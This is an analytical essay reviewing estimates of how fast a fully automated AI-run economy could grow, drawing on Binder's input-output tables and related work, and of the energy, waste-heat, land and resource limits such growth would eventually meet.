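Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving, made this calculation for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts. He starts from the official 2017 table, reduced to 398 sectors, and assumes that machines do all the work and that no other technology improves. He measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because full automation would radically change the prices needed for the conversion.

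His growth rates assume continuous compounding. A rate of 0.61 a year means output grows 84 percent in a year and doubles every 1.1 years. On this scale, the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth is a rate of 0.26. Each row of the table adds one cost to those above it.

| Yearly growth rate | Plants run as they do now | Full capacity in existing shifts | Round the clock, with normal stoppages | Every hour of the week |
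|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With dearer mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Doubling time after all costs (years) | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The free-labour rates depend on how much equipment each industry holds, how fast it wears out and how many hours it runs. Binder includes the public roads, water systems and power utilities that industry relies on, which raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. Running plants for longer has a large effect because the same equipment then produces more new equipment. He expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots could change tools quickly but furnaces would still have to cool. A cruder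 calculation for other rich countries gives similar results, from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France at current hours. This range excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures look distorted.

An automated economy has to build its own robots and computers. Binder prices a robot body at $30,000. If it works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Binder also assumes, as Erdil and Besiroglu do, that 10^15 operations a second match a human brain. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could then replace about 130 workers. These costs barely slow growth, since robots and data centres together make up only about 2 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy. Construction and machinery make up 37 percent of that output, compared with 6 percent of the economy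 today.

Lags matter because a half-built factory produces nothing. At a 5 percent interest rate, a two-year wait adds about 10 percent to the cost of capital. In an economy growing at 0.8 a year, the same resources could have multiplied almost fivefold in that time. The table assumes average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders install materials throughout construction, right up until the factory opens. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

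The last cost is consumption. Binder uses a standard rule for how much a patient planner would save:

growth rate = (highest possible rate − discount rate) / η

The discount rate measures impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Binder's results fit a discount rate of 0.1 and an η of 1.5. With plants running round the clock, these values imply that owners reinvest a little over half of what remains after replacing worn-out capital. Binder offers this as an illustration, and the input-output table doesn't determine how much people would save. At today's operating hours, the final growth rate of 0.23 works out to 26 percent a year, just short of explosive growth.

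### Poorer ore, less oil and an electric grid

The row for more expensive mining and fuel shows the case where mines and wells need twice as much capital per unit of output. For metals, this is about right for the first few doublings. Copper ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today. A mine with ore half as rich has to dig and crush twice as much rock to produce the same amount of metal, so Binder assumes it also needs twice as much capital.

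Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would require mining about as much again as people have mined in all of history. Binder estimates that copper mines would then need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as they do today, rising to 2 times in an economy five times today's size and 3.3 times in one ten times today's size. Iron is far more plentiful, and iron mines would need only 1.4 times as much capital per tonne even in an economy ten times today's size. Since a fast-growing economy uses mostly steel, poorer metal ores would lower its growth rate by only about 0.02.

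But an economy that doubled every year would grow tenfold in under four years. By then copper ore would contain only about 0.15 percent copper. Below about 0.1 percent, copper atoms are locked inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and getting them out may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, and deep-sea deposits hold a lot of nickel and cobalt. Some scarcer metals have worse substitutes. For example, magnets made without rare earths store about a tenth as much energy. Binder's figures are good evidence that ore wouldn't prevent the first few doublings, but they don't cover much growth beyond that.

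Oil would run short sooner. People have used about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that about a third of the oil used so far went into building the capital that exists today. Doubling that capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned for other purposes in the meantime. Growing the economy to five times its present size would take at least 2,500 billion, more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last longer, but Binder notes that burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

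He therefore also models an economy that runs entirely on electricity. Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so he replaces three units of fuel with one of electricity. Assuming that plants run round the clock and that there are no lags or consumption, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45 on solar power with four hours of battery storage, or to 0.50 on nuclear power. Both figures use projected costs for 2030. Solar power without batteries would allow 0.68, but factories would stop at night. Four hours of storage would not keep them running all night either, and the model leaves out new transmission lines, so 0.45 is probably too high for a grid that relied only on solar power.

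Binder doubles mining and fuel costs partly to cover the switch to renewable power, but this lowers the rate only to 0.70. His electric grids slow growth much more, lowering the maximum rate to 0.45. Under the same saving rule, that leaves growth of 0.23, again 26 percent a year, and construction lags would reduce it further. An economy that gave up fossil fuels but used today's methods might therefore double every three to four years rather than every two.

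### The years of retooling

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States mostly produces services and consumer goods, so it would first have to build up its heavy industry. The two-industry example illustrates the delay. An economy that starts with too many factories and too few power plants, and puts every new machine into power plants, grows by 7 percent in the first year, 12 in the second, 17 in the third and 23 in the fourth.

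In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a coarser table of 71 sectors to calculate the fastest growth path from today's economy, along which consumption never falls below its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity takes longest because the power industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each unit it adds. If plants ran round the clock, electricity output would double in 2.4 years and again 1.4 years later. At today's operating hours, the first doubling would take 4.3 years.

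Construction lags lengthen the 2.4 years to about four, and with plausible saving rates the first doubling takes four to five years. Saving more than about 70 percent of output doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Stripping unused offices and shops for parts saves a few months at most. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

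A doubling in four to five years is growth of 15 to 19 percent a year. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an essay by an engineer who builds AI systems, notes that China's electricity production grew by about 14.2 percent a year from 2004 to 2007, and that South Korea's physical capital grew by about 13.2 percent a year at its peak. The first phase of Binder's expansion would therefore be only somewhat faster than the best that large industrial economies have managed, but the later doublings, at one to two years each, have no precedent.

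The expansion could also start small. In a simpler model, investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate, fully automated industry that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13 percent of GDP, and in about twelve years if they invest only 0.1 percent.

### Faster methods, old and new

Today's production methods suit expensive workers and low interest rates. Firms would choose other methods if machine labour were cheap and returns on capital were very high. The third part of the series estimates how much this change would speed up growth, using only methods that exist now or existed in the past.

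An economy without human workers needs no offices, canteens or payroll departments. If plants run round the clock and builders work as fast as the best do now, leaving these out raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Firms would also buy less durable equipment. A machine built to last 30 years is a poor purchase in an economy that doubles every year, because by the end of the machine's life the economy would be a billion times larger and the machine would be a negligible part of it.

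The first calculation also makes the cautious assumption that each industry combines labour and equipment in the same proportions as now (an elasticity of substitution of zero). But machine labour would cost only about 8 percent of a human wage, so with a realistic elasticity, half of all industries would more than halve their ordinary equipment per unit of output and more than double the robots and computers that do the work. Together with better management, which brings average plants closer to the best, these changes raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41.

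An automated economy would also grow faster if it used some older production methods. The highest possible growth rate of the US economy, treating labour as free, has more than halved since 1947, because firms replaced workers with machines and each unit of output came to need more capital. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery was expensive to run with human labour, but it might be the better choice with robots. Binder lets an economy pick the cheapest method for each of 97 comparable goods from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. If the economy also drops its offices, improves its management and buys shorter-lived equipment, the highest possible growth rate reaches 1.69 to 1.84.

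Binder's central estimate for existing methods is a rate between 1 and 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The evidence for the upper half of that range is thin. The AI model Claude supplied the limits on how much cheaper firms could make each type of equipment, and Binder says they aren't based on measurements. The rate is 1.12 if he counts only the savings on offices and services and the old methods he can compare in physical units, such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. He also hasn't recalculated the effects of depletion for the new mix of methods.

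Waiting times limit how much any of these improvements can add. If capital produces new capital at the rate r, and each new piece takes a time L to start working, then

g = r × e^(−gL)

If new machines take half a year to build and r is 1, the economy grows at a rate of 0.70 per year. Making machines ten times as productive raises r to 10 but growth only to 2.65, less than four times as fast. Once machines are cheap and productive enough, growth depends mostly on build times, such as how long concrete takes to set and chips take to manufacture.

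### How soon a power source repays its energy

A power source takes energy to build. Its energy payback time is how long it must run to produce that much energy. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all its energy went into making more panels, the number of panels could not grow at a rate above

1 / energy payback time

which in this case is a tenth per day, or a doubling every week.

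Present-day solar panels are much slower. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* puts their payback time at about a year and concludes that an economy running only on solar power couldn't grow by more than 100 percent a year unless it used less electricity per unit of output. Binder's input-output table gives a payback time of about 1.6 years for a solar-powered grid, which is longer because he counts everything the power industry uses. That caps the growth rate at 0.64 a year. Once the economy runs on solar power, every other industry he compares has a payback time of about a month or less.

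In the fourth part of the series, he asks how far better engineering could shorten it. Most of the material in a solar panel protects it from the weather for 25 years. He sketches a system made to last one year, with very thin light-absorbing layers under a plastic film. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

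This figure leaves out the energy needed to build the smelters and factories that make the panels. A factory that runs for decades spreads its own energy cost over so many panels that each one's share is tiny. When the economy doubles every few weeks, most factories are only a few weeks old and have made few panels. In days, and with g as the growth rate per day, Binder's estimate becomes

payback time = 10.4 + 154 × g

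The growth rate g can be at most one divided by the payback time. The two settle at a payback time of about 19 days, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in production and in building the factories lengthen the doubling time to 16 days. It stays between about ten days and a month across the designs considered, with delays of up to twelve days at each step of the supply chain.

A doubling time of weeks is a bound on the power system, and the rest of the economy would probably grow more slowly. When Binder makes energy free in his tables, the highest growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools then limit growth. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips might be harder to speed up than power because of their long supply chains. The power system's design also relies on perovskite tandem solar cells, which nobody yet makes on a large scale.

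### A year per doubling, by another route

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate a similar starting speed with much simpler arithmetic. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, through phones or sensors that watch each task and give advice. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, multiplying a factor of two for more productive workers by three for better-run firms and two for office workers who switch to manual jobs. They expect fully automated factories to follow, and eventually machines built on the scale of molecules.

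They estimate the first doubling time of the robots in two ways. US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so a manufacturing sector that made only more of itself would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. Alternatively, a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. But robot makers would also have to build new factories, which take longer to pay for themselves, and this raises the second estimate to about a year.

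The agreement with Binder is weaker support than a match between independent estimates would be. Davidson and Hadshar credit their first method to Binder and a colleague, and both calculations rely on how much American factories produce per dollar of equipment. Davidson and Hadshar also call their work a rough research note and put less weight on the robot-price method.

They also expect growth to accelerate. In many industries, costs halve each time production doubles a certain number of times. From these industries' figures, they expect the number of robots to double one to five times before robots cost half as much to make, which would double their growth rate. If three doublings is typical, the first three would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. The total could never exceed six years, however many doublings followed. This is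 finite-time divergence again, and some minimum building time would have to stop it.

Davidson and Hadshar guess at that minimum by looking at animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so they think robots might eventually double in days or weeks. But rats eat food that other organisms have made, and they don't need to build equipment such as steel mills. The comparison therefore shows that complex objects can copy themselves quickly, but not that an industrial economy could. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a single type of equipment whose cost fell more slowly could hold back the growth of all the other types.

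### What the estimates take for granted

Binder's calculation requires machines to do every job in mining, manufacturing, construction and power. It doesn't require them to replace doctors or babysitters, since these jobs are not part of making more machines. Binder also argues that a few tasks machines can't do would matter less than one might expect. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. This assumes that workers such as accountants can learn the remaining task, and that people do it close to the factories. Once labour ran short, the task would limit growth, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, unless machines could do it by then, as Binder expects.

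The price of robots matters more than Binder suggests in his August 2026 article. He writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would not affect growth significantly, but in his own table, with plants running round the clock, it cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. When he made the calculation, full-size humanoid robots cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, though makers produced them in small numbers. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000. A price of $30,000 is plausible with mass production, since a robot contains much the same parts as a car. But no robot on sale can do all the work of a miner or an electrician, and a more capable one might cost more.

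Averages can also hide a bottleneck. One line in the table may combine simple parts that any workshop can make with parts that only one company in the world can make. Advanced chips are a likely example of the second kind. The calculation assumes that the whole sector can expand at the same cost.

Permits and local opposition are harder to put into a table. Delay alone would have to be extreme to bring growth down to ordinary levels. In the lag formula above, if all new capital waited five years before producing anything, an economy that could otherwise grow at 0.79 would still grow at 0.24, or 27 percent a year. Refusal, unlike delay, would prevent a factory from being built at all. Binder thinks that refusals would not hold everywhere. If one state or country refused the robots, another would accept them and grow richer and better armed, and the temptation to do so would persist. The argument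 is reasonable for rival states, but weaker if the suppliers of a few essential parts are in countries that agree to hold back.

Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years at times of high demand. These industries drew workers, steel and electricity from a much larger economy. When the whole economy expands, nobody outside it can supply the inputs, so the growth records of China and South Korea are a better comparison. That comparison is also imperfect, because both countries needed people for every factory they built and had to feed and house them out of the same output. Their peak growth rates therefore don't set a limit for an economy without workers, but they were only a little over half the lowest rate in Binder's table, 26 percent a year.

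Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder about the series for a podcast, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Someone who reposted the episode on a forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible, but "say very little about its likelihood". That is correct, because we can't learn from an input-output table whether AI will ever do all the work of a mine, or whether voters will allow a thousand new power plants. Binder partly agrees. He writes that forecasting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen, and that this prediction may be right.

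His results are more useful against the view that full automation will happen but growth will still be only 4 or 5 percent a year. Even if people consumed four-fifths of output, roughly as they do now, electricity production in his model would double in under six years, or grow more than 12 percent a year, before accounting for construction lags. Anyone who expects much slower growth from a fully automated economy has to explain what would stop construction, such as governments refusing permission or owners seeing no use for more machines.

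## Energy, waste heat and land as limits on total output

An automated economy that doubled every year or two would eventually reach limits that building more could not raise. The Earth receives a fixed amount of sunlight, has a fixed area of land, and can shed only so much heat while staying cool enough to live on. These limits cap the level of output, so their importance depends on how far output could grow before reaching them and how long that would take.

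### The planet's energy budget

World energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, up 1.7 percent from 2024, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts), or 2,300 watts per person, roughly the power drawn by an electric kettle running continuously.

Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at a far higher rate. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put it at 5.47 million exajoules a year, or about 173,000 terawatts. The planet reflects 30 percent of this back into space and absorbs the other 121,000 terawatts. Absorbed sunlight is therefore about 6,400 times as large as human energy use. (Trammell and Korinek's ratio of a little over 5,000 is lower because it counts only the sunlight that reaches the ground.)

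Another large energy source is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater that could fuel fusion reactors. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate how much there is, and that amount would last about 26 billion years at today's rate of energy use. Nobody runs a commercial fusion plant yet, but if one worked, the tightest limit would be heat rather than fuel.

### Why energy use warms the planet

Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat at the Earth's surface. A train uses electricity to get up to speed, and its motion then warms the air, the rails and the brakes. The light from a lamp warms the walls that absorb it. A computer chip turns practically all its electricity into heat at once, whatever it computes. A little energy stays stored in refined metals or escapes into space as light and radio waves.

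In physicist Tom Murphy's dialogue *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, on the blog Do the Math, an economist asks whether technology could beam this heat away. The physicist replies that lasers and radio beams are high-grade energy, whereas waste heat is low-grade, and engines can turn only a small part of it back into useful work. The heat has to leave as the infrared radiation that every warm body emits.

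A warmer planet glows more strongly, so its temperature settles where the heat going out matches the heat coming in. For each square metre of the Earth's surface,

absorbed sunlight + heat from energy use = σ × T⁴

where T is the temperature at which the planet radiates, in degrees above absolute zero, and σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸). Absorbed sunlight averages about 240 watts per square metre, and today's energy use adds about 0.04. If energy use reached 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, it would add 2.4 watts per square metre. That would take about 1,200 terawatts, 64 times what people use now.

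For comparison, Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, puts the planet's present energy imbalance from climate change at about 1 watt per square metre. By the formula alone, an extra 2.4 watts would warm the Earth by about 0.6°C, but the real effect would be larger, mainly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. In proportion, 2.4 watts would add nearly 2°C to any warming from greenhouse gases. Some places would warm earlier, because people release heat mostly where they live and work. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* cites forecasts that heat from cities will warm whole continents by 0.4 to 0.9°C by 2100.

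Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid this problem, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only where they are darker than the surface they cover. Land area limits their output instead. Present panels convert about 20 percent of sunlight to electricity. At that efficiency, half a million square kilometres of panels could supply the 19 terawatts the world uses today. Panels on all 100 million square kilometres of habitable land would supply about 3,700 terawatts, nearly 200 times today's use, but would leave no room for farms.

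### Headroom in doublings and in years

The table shows how much room for growth these ceilings leave, assuming that energy use grows in step with the economy. The 30-year column represents the historical pace. Murphy's round figure for growth over the past century is 2.3 percent a year, which means doubling about every 30 years and growing tenfold per century.

| Ceiling | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings left | Years, doubling every 30 years | Years, doubling every 2 years | Years, doubling every year |
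|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat at 1 percent of absorbed sunlight | 64 | 6.0 | 180 | 12 | 6 |
| Solar panels on all habitable land | 200 | 7.6 | 230 | 15 | 8 |
| Waste heat at 10 percent of absorbed sunlight | 640 | 9.3 | 280 | 19 | 9 |
| Waste heat equal to absorbed sunlight | 6,400 | 12.6 | 380 | 25 | 13 |
| Surface at 100°C, by the simple formula | 14,000 | 13.8 | 410 | 28 | 14 |
| The Sun's entire output | 20 trillion | 44 | 1,330 | 88 | 44 |

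The 10 percent row marks roughly where the Earth could become uninhabitable. In a runaway greenhouse, evaporating water traps heat faster than the planet can radiate it, until the oceans boil. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) cites climate models in which this begins once sunlight strengthens by 10 percent, and others in which it takes more than 21 percent. The higher threshold would allow about one more doubling of waste heat.

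At the historical pace, even the nearest of these limits is 180 years away, so people planning for the next few decades can reasonably ignore them. But an economy that doubled every one or two years, as Binder's tables suggest a fully automated one might, would reach the limits on Earth within 6 to 28 years. Better measurement of the limits would make little difference to such an economy. A limit ten times higher than anyone thought would take another century to reach at the historical pace, but only a little more than three extra years if the economy doubled annually.

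None of the ceilings is low enough to prevent explosive growth from starting. At 30 percent a year, energy use would take 16 years to grow 64-fold. If a tenth of that energy went to robots that drew 500 watts each, it could run about 240 billion of them, around 30 for every person alive today.

The lowest ceiling in the table is a choice, however, and governments could set a lower one. If they agreed to allow only half a watt of extra heat per square metre, there would be room for fewer than four doublings. An economy that doubled every year would then have to stop expanding its use of fuels and fusion within four years, though it could still add solar panels. Such an agreement would be hard to reach and harder to keep, for the same reasons Binder doubts that every country would refuse the robots.

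### Data centres growing at 15 percent a year

Nachtrieb and Smith apply this kind of arithmetic to AI. If energy use grows at a steady rate r, it reaches any ceiling after

t = k / r

years, where k is the natural logarithm of the ceiling divided by today's use. They calculate a k of 9.1 for all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, 10 for what they call the Kelvin limit, at which waste heat brings the surface to 100°C, and 30.6 for the Sun's whole output. With growth of 15 percent a year, these limits are 61, 67 and 204 years away. The deuterium that would last 26 billion years at constant use would be gone in 147.

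The 15 percent growth rate comes from data centres, whose electricity use has grown that fast for the past five years and made up about 1.5 percent of the world total in 2024. The 67-year estimate, however, applies that rate to all the energy the world uses. If only data centres grew this fast, starting from 1.5 percent, they would need at least another 28 years to reach the same limit. The estimate also errs in the other direction. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface reached the boiling point of water. The 1 percent threshold is a better guide. If all energy use grew by 15 percent a year, it would cross that threshold in 28 years, while data centres alone would take at least 56.

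Nachtrieb and Smith also simulate the growth of supply. In their simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, and fusion then sustains growth until the deuterium runs out in 2200. The simulation can't be right as a forecast, even on their own assumptions, because energy use would have passed the Kelvin limit many decades earlier. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would gain if industry had to move into space, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

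Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that, if computing keeps growing exponentially, AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades will be thermodynamics and the finite heat capacity of the Earth. However, heat capacity only delays warming, and the lasting limit is how fast the Earth can radiate heat into space. Computing can also grow much faster than its energy use as long as chips keep getting more efficient.

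### Growth in value without growth in energy

Murphy extrapolates energy use to the boiling point to show that its growth has to stop. He thinks it will probably stop within decades, as fossil fuels decline, well before energy use gets anywhere near that point. His main argument is about what happens to the economy afterwards.

So far, the world economy has grown faster than its energy use. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports that energy use has grown sixfold and the economy fourteenfold in the roughly 75 years since the Energy Institute's review first appeared, so the energy used per dollar of output has fallen by more than half. Murphy accepts this trend but doubts that it can last. Part of it comes from more efficient machines, and efficiency has a maximum. In Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), he points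 out that a device that is 50 percent efficient can at most double its efficiency. LED lamps are already within a factor of three of the physical limit for white light.

The rest of the trend comes from people spending more on things that use little energy, such as counselling or fine art. Murphy supposes that half the economy depends on physical resources when their supply stops growing, and that total output continues to grow tenfold per century. The physical part would shrink to 5 percent of the economy after 100 years and half a percent after 200. Food, energy and materials would be almost free, even though everyone needs them and their supply is fixed. Murphy finds this absurd, since one rich person could then buy up the whole supply and raise the price. He concludes that the physical share must stop falling eventually, and that the whole economy then stops growing. If the share can't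 go below a quarter, output can at most double after physical growth ends.

Abbot, a geophysicist, and Malani, an economist and legal scholar, reply that Murphy makes a category error, because GDP measures what people pay for things, which is not a physical quantity. A new pill that prevents dementia uses hardly any more energy than an old one that doesn't, but people would pay far more for it. Similarly, television let a show on one stage entertain millions of people.

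They are right that no law of physics fixes the value of a joule, but this does not answer Murphy's argument, which is about how much people would pay for a fixed supply of necessities. His argument is the two-good model with physical resources as the scarce good, so output has a ceiling if the elasticity of substitution is below one. Farming's shrinking share of GDP is not a counterexample, because the supply of food was growing rather than fixed. The height of the ceiling depends on how low the share of physical resources could fall, and Murphy calls his own figure of a quarter arbitrary. If the share could fall from half to 1 percent, output could still grow 50-fold.

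The reply is also weaker for AI capital than for GDP. A better pill adds to output without adding machines. But a robot needs a minimum amount of energy to lift a tonne of ore, however much the ore is worth. With a fixed energy supply, robots could become more valuable, but their number could not grow without limit unless each one used less and less energy.

### Abbot and Malani's model

To compare the two positions, Abbot and Malani start from an identity:

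growth in energy use = population growth + growth in income per person − growth in output per unit of energy

From 1965 to 2020, energy use grew by 2.07 percent a year, population by 1.54 percent, income per person by 1.73 percent, and output per unit of energy by 1.2 percent. If energy use stopped growing and output per unit of energy kept improving at the same pace, income per person could still grow by 1.2 percent a year with a constant population, about 70 percent of the historical rate. If instead population stopped growing but energy use per person kept growing at its historical rate, total energy use would grow by 0.53 percent a year, and a runaway greenhouse effect would be more than a thousand years away.

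These gains matter a great deal when an economy grows by 2 or 3 percent a year, but hardly at all when it grows explosively. If the economy doubled every two years, an efficiency improvement of 1.2 percent a year would delay reaching the 1 percent heat threshold, otherwise crossed in year 12, by about five months. AI might speed up the improvement, but even a tenfold gain in efficiency, which Murphy thinks is out of reach in most uses, would delay it by less than seven years.

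The second model includes research. Productivity rises as more people look for ideas, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. How soon energy use reaches the heat limit depends heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If productivity keeps growing at its historical rate, energy use reaches the limit in about 300 years. If ideas get harder to find as quickly as in the median industry that economists have studied, it takes less than 100 years. With slightly more favourable assumptions than the historical trend, energy use takes over a thousand years to reach the limit, or never reaches it.

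The range is this wide because Abbot and Malani assume that output keeps growing at its historical rate and then calculate how much energy this would require. They estimate that energy makes up only about 2 percent of costs, so its exponent in the production function is about 0.02. If productivity leaves output 1 percent short, energy use has to rise by about 65 percent to make up the difference. Abbot and Malani acknowledge that they leave prices out. In a real economy, energy would become expensive and growth would slow long before anyone used that much.

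The same small exponent makes a fixed energy supply appear to limit output very little. By the arithmetic used earlier for land, an economy with an exponent of 0.98 on everything except energy could multiply its capital a million billion times without using any more energy. No set of physical machines could do this. Abbot and Malani accept that production functions of this kind violate the laws of thermodynamics, but expect corrected ones to give equally uncertain dates. Their model is a good reason not to be sure that growth at the historical pace must end within a few centuries, but it provides little evidence about growth ten times as fast.

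### When a fixed amount of land holds output down

According to Erdil and Besiroglu, cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. The built-up area could therefore grow 67-fold, or about six doublings, which is almost exactly the number of doublings left before the 1 percent heat threshold. Taller buildings would add more space.

Producers have so far needed little extra land. Between 1960 and 2016, by Abbot and Malani's figures, the world's land use grew by only 0.07 percent a year while output per unit of land grew by 3.85 percent, so output rose more than eightfold on about 4 percent more land. Part of the reason is that farmers used more of other inputs. The use of nitrogen, mostly for fertiliser, grew by 4.15 percent a year, or elevenfold between 1960 and 2019. Fertiliser factories run largely on natural gas, so farmers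 were in effect replacing land with energy. This works well while energy is plentiful, but it makes output depend more on energy, which is also limited.

How far such replacement can go depends on the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else. Jones and Tonetti's formula for automated tasks also gives the maximum increase in output for an economy with unlimited machines but a fixed supply of land. If land and other natural resources account for 5 percent of costs, the upper end of Trammell and Korinek's estimate, output could grow less than fourfold with an elasticity of 0.3, 20-fold with 0.5, and 160,000-fold with 0.8. With an elasticity of one or more, there is no ceiling, though growth slows if the elasticity is exactly one.

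At the low end, land would stop growth well before waste heat did. One sign of this would be landowners collecting a growing share of all income as the economy expanded. Farmland's share has fallen over the past two centuries, but better technology may have outweighed the scarcity of land, and nobody has tested what would happen if machines multiplied 50-fold within a decade.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, stresses that growth eventually fades if the exponent on accumulable inputs is even slightly below one. That is true, but in the earlier calculation for land, growth faded only after about a millionfold expansion. The same essay quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says that producing 30 times as much GDP would take more of the resources we currently use than the world has. Binder's figures suggest that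 Morris is right about copper and oil, and 30-fold growth is only about five doublings. An automated economy would have to switch to other materials during those doublings.

Robots don't eat, so a robot economy would not need more farmland as its workforce grew, unlike earlier economies. But its solar panels would compete with farms for land. Supplying 64 times today's energy with current panels would take about a third of all habitable land, much of which people now farm.

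### Whether physical limits could block an explosion

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "very unlikely" that fundamental physical limits would block explosive growth this century if AI automates most work. They can't think of a plausible case in which such a limit, rather than a shortage of engineering skill, stops growth early on. They are slightly less confident about land and energy, which nobody can accumulate, and call it "unlikely" that these would prevent an explosion. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the beginning of agriculture, and one bottleneck, slowing population growth, has appeared in that time. If that rate is typical, there is a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold again, but they put the real chance much lower because they calculate that land and energy use can still grow so much.

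Two mistakes in their energy figures weaken their own case. They overstate world energy use by about a factor of two and understate the sunlight reaching the Earth by about a factor of four. Correcting both makes the headroom about eight times as large, enough for three more doublings of energy use. But they also leave out waste heat, which reduces the headroom by more than a factor of eight if people refuse to let the planet warm by several degrees.

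Magnus Vinding (2021) argues in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that many technologies have little room left to improve. The best solar panels already convert more than 40 percent of sunlight into electricity. Electric motors and pumps are about 90 percent efficient, so no amount of intelligence could make them ten times as efficient.

This rules out one way around the energy limit but does not lower the limit. An economy that can't improve its motors can still build more of them, and Binder's fast growth rates don't require better motors. A system can also be wasteful even when its best parts are efficient. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* reports that fossil fuels supply 86 percent of the world's energy and that burning them wastes roughly two-thirds of the energy they contain. Replacing them with electricity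 could provide the same useful energy from less than half the supply, slightly more than doubling efficiency. Even a perfect car engine could waste most of its work moving a tonne of steel to carry one person. Vinding is right that such gains run out, and at explosive growth rates they would run out within a few years.

In another essay, *The future of growth*, Vinding uses physical limits to argue that growth rates must fall to near zero fairly soon on a cosmic timescale. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if the economy kept doubling every 15 years, then after 3,000 years each atom in our galaxy would have to support an economy as large as one person's today. Hanson expects a new era in which the economy doubles in about 15 days. At that pace, Vinding notes, the same growth would take less than 30 years, so the limits would arrive within a century or two. He thinks the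 fastest growth may already be behind us. His physical argument does not support this view, because it is equally consistent with a short and very large burst of growth.

### Moving industry into space

All the ceilings above assume that industry stays on Earth. Abbot and Malani point out that the waste-heat limit would no longer apply if people moved power generation and industry into space, even if they stayed on Earth themselves. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Solar collectors around the Sun could in principle catch the rest, which would raise the headroom from 6–14 doublings to 44. Companies have begun to plan for a small part of this, and SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres, according to Nachtrieb and Smith.

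Machines in space would still have to get rid of their heat. In a vacuum, a data centre can cool itself only by radiating, and a flat radiator near room temperature gives off about 900 watts per square metre, counting both sides. A data centre that used one gigawatt would need more than a square kilometre of radiator. A space industry also could not supply the Earth with unlimited energy, because power beamed down from satellites would end as heat here, just like power from fusion, and would count against the same limit. The industry could send down finished goods and the results of computation without warming the planet much.

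Industry on Earth would at first have to build the rockets, collectors and orbital factories. An economy that doubled every year would have only 6 to 14 years to do this before heat or land limited its growth. If the space industry were not ready by then, growth would pause until it was.

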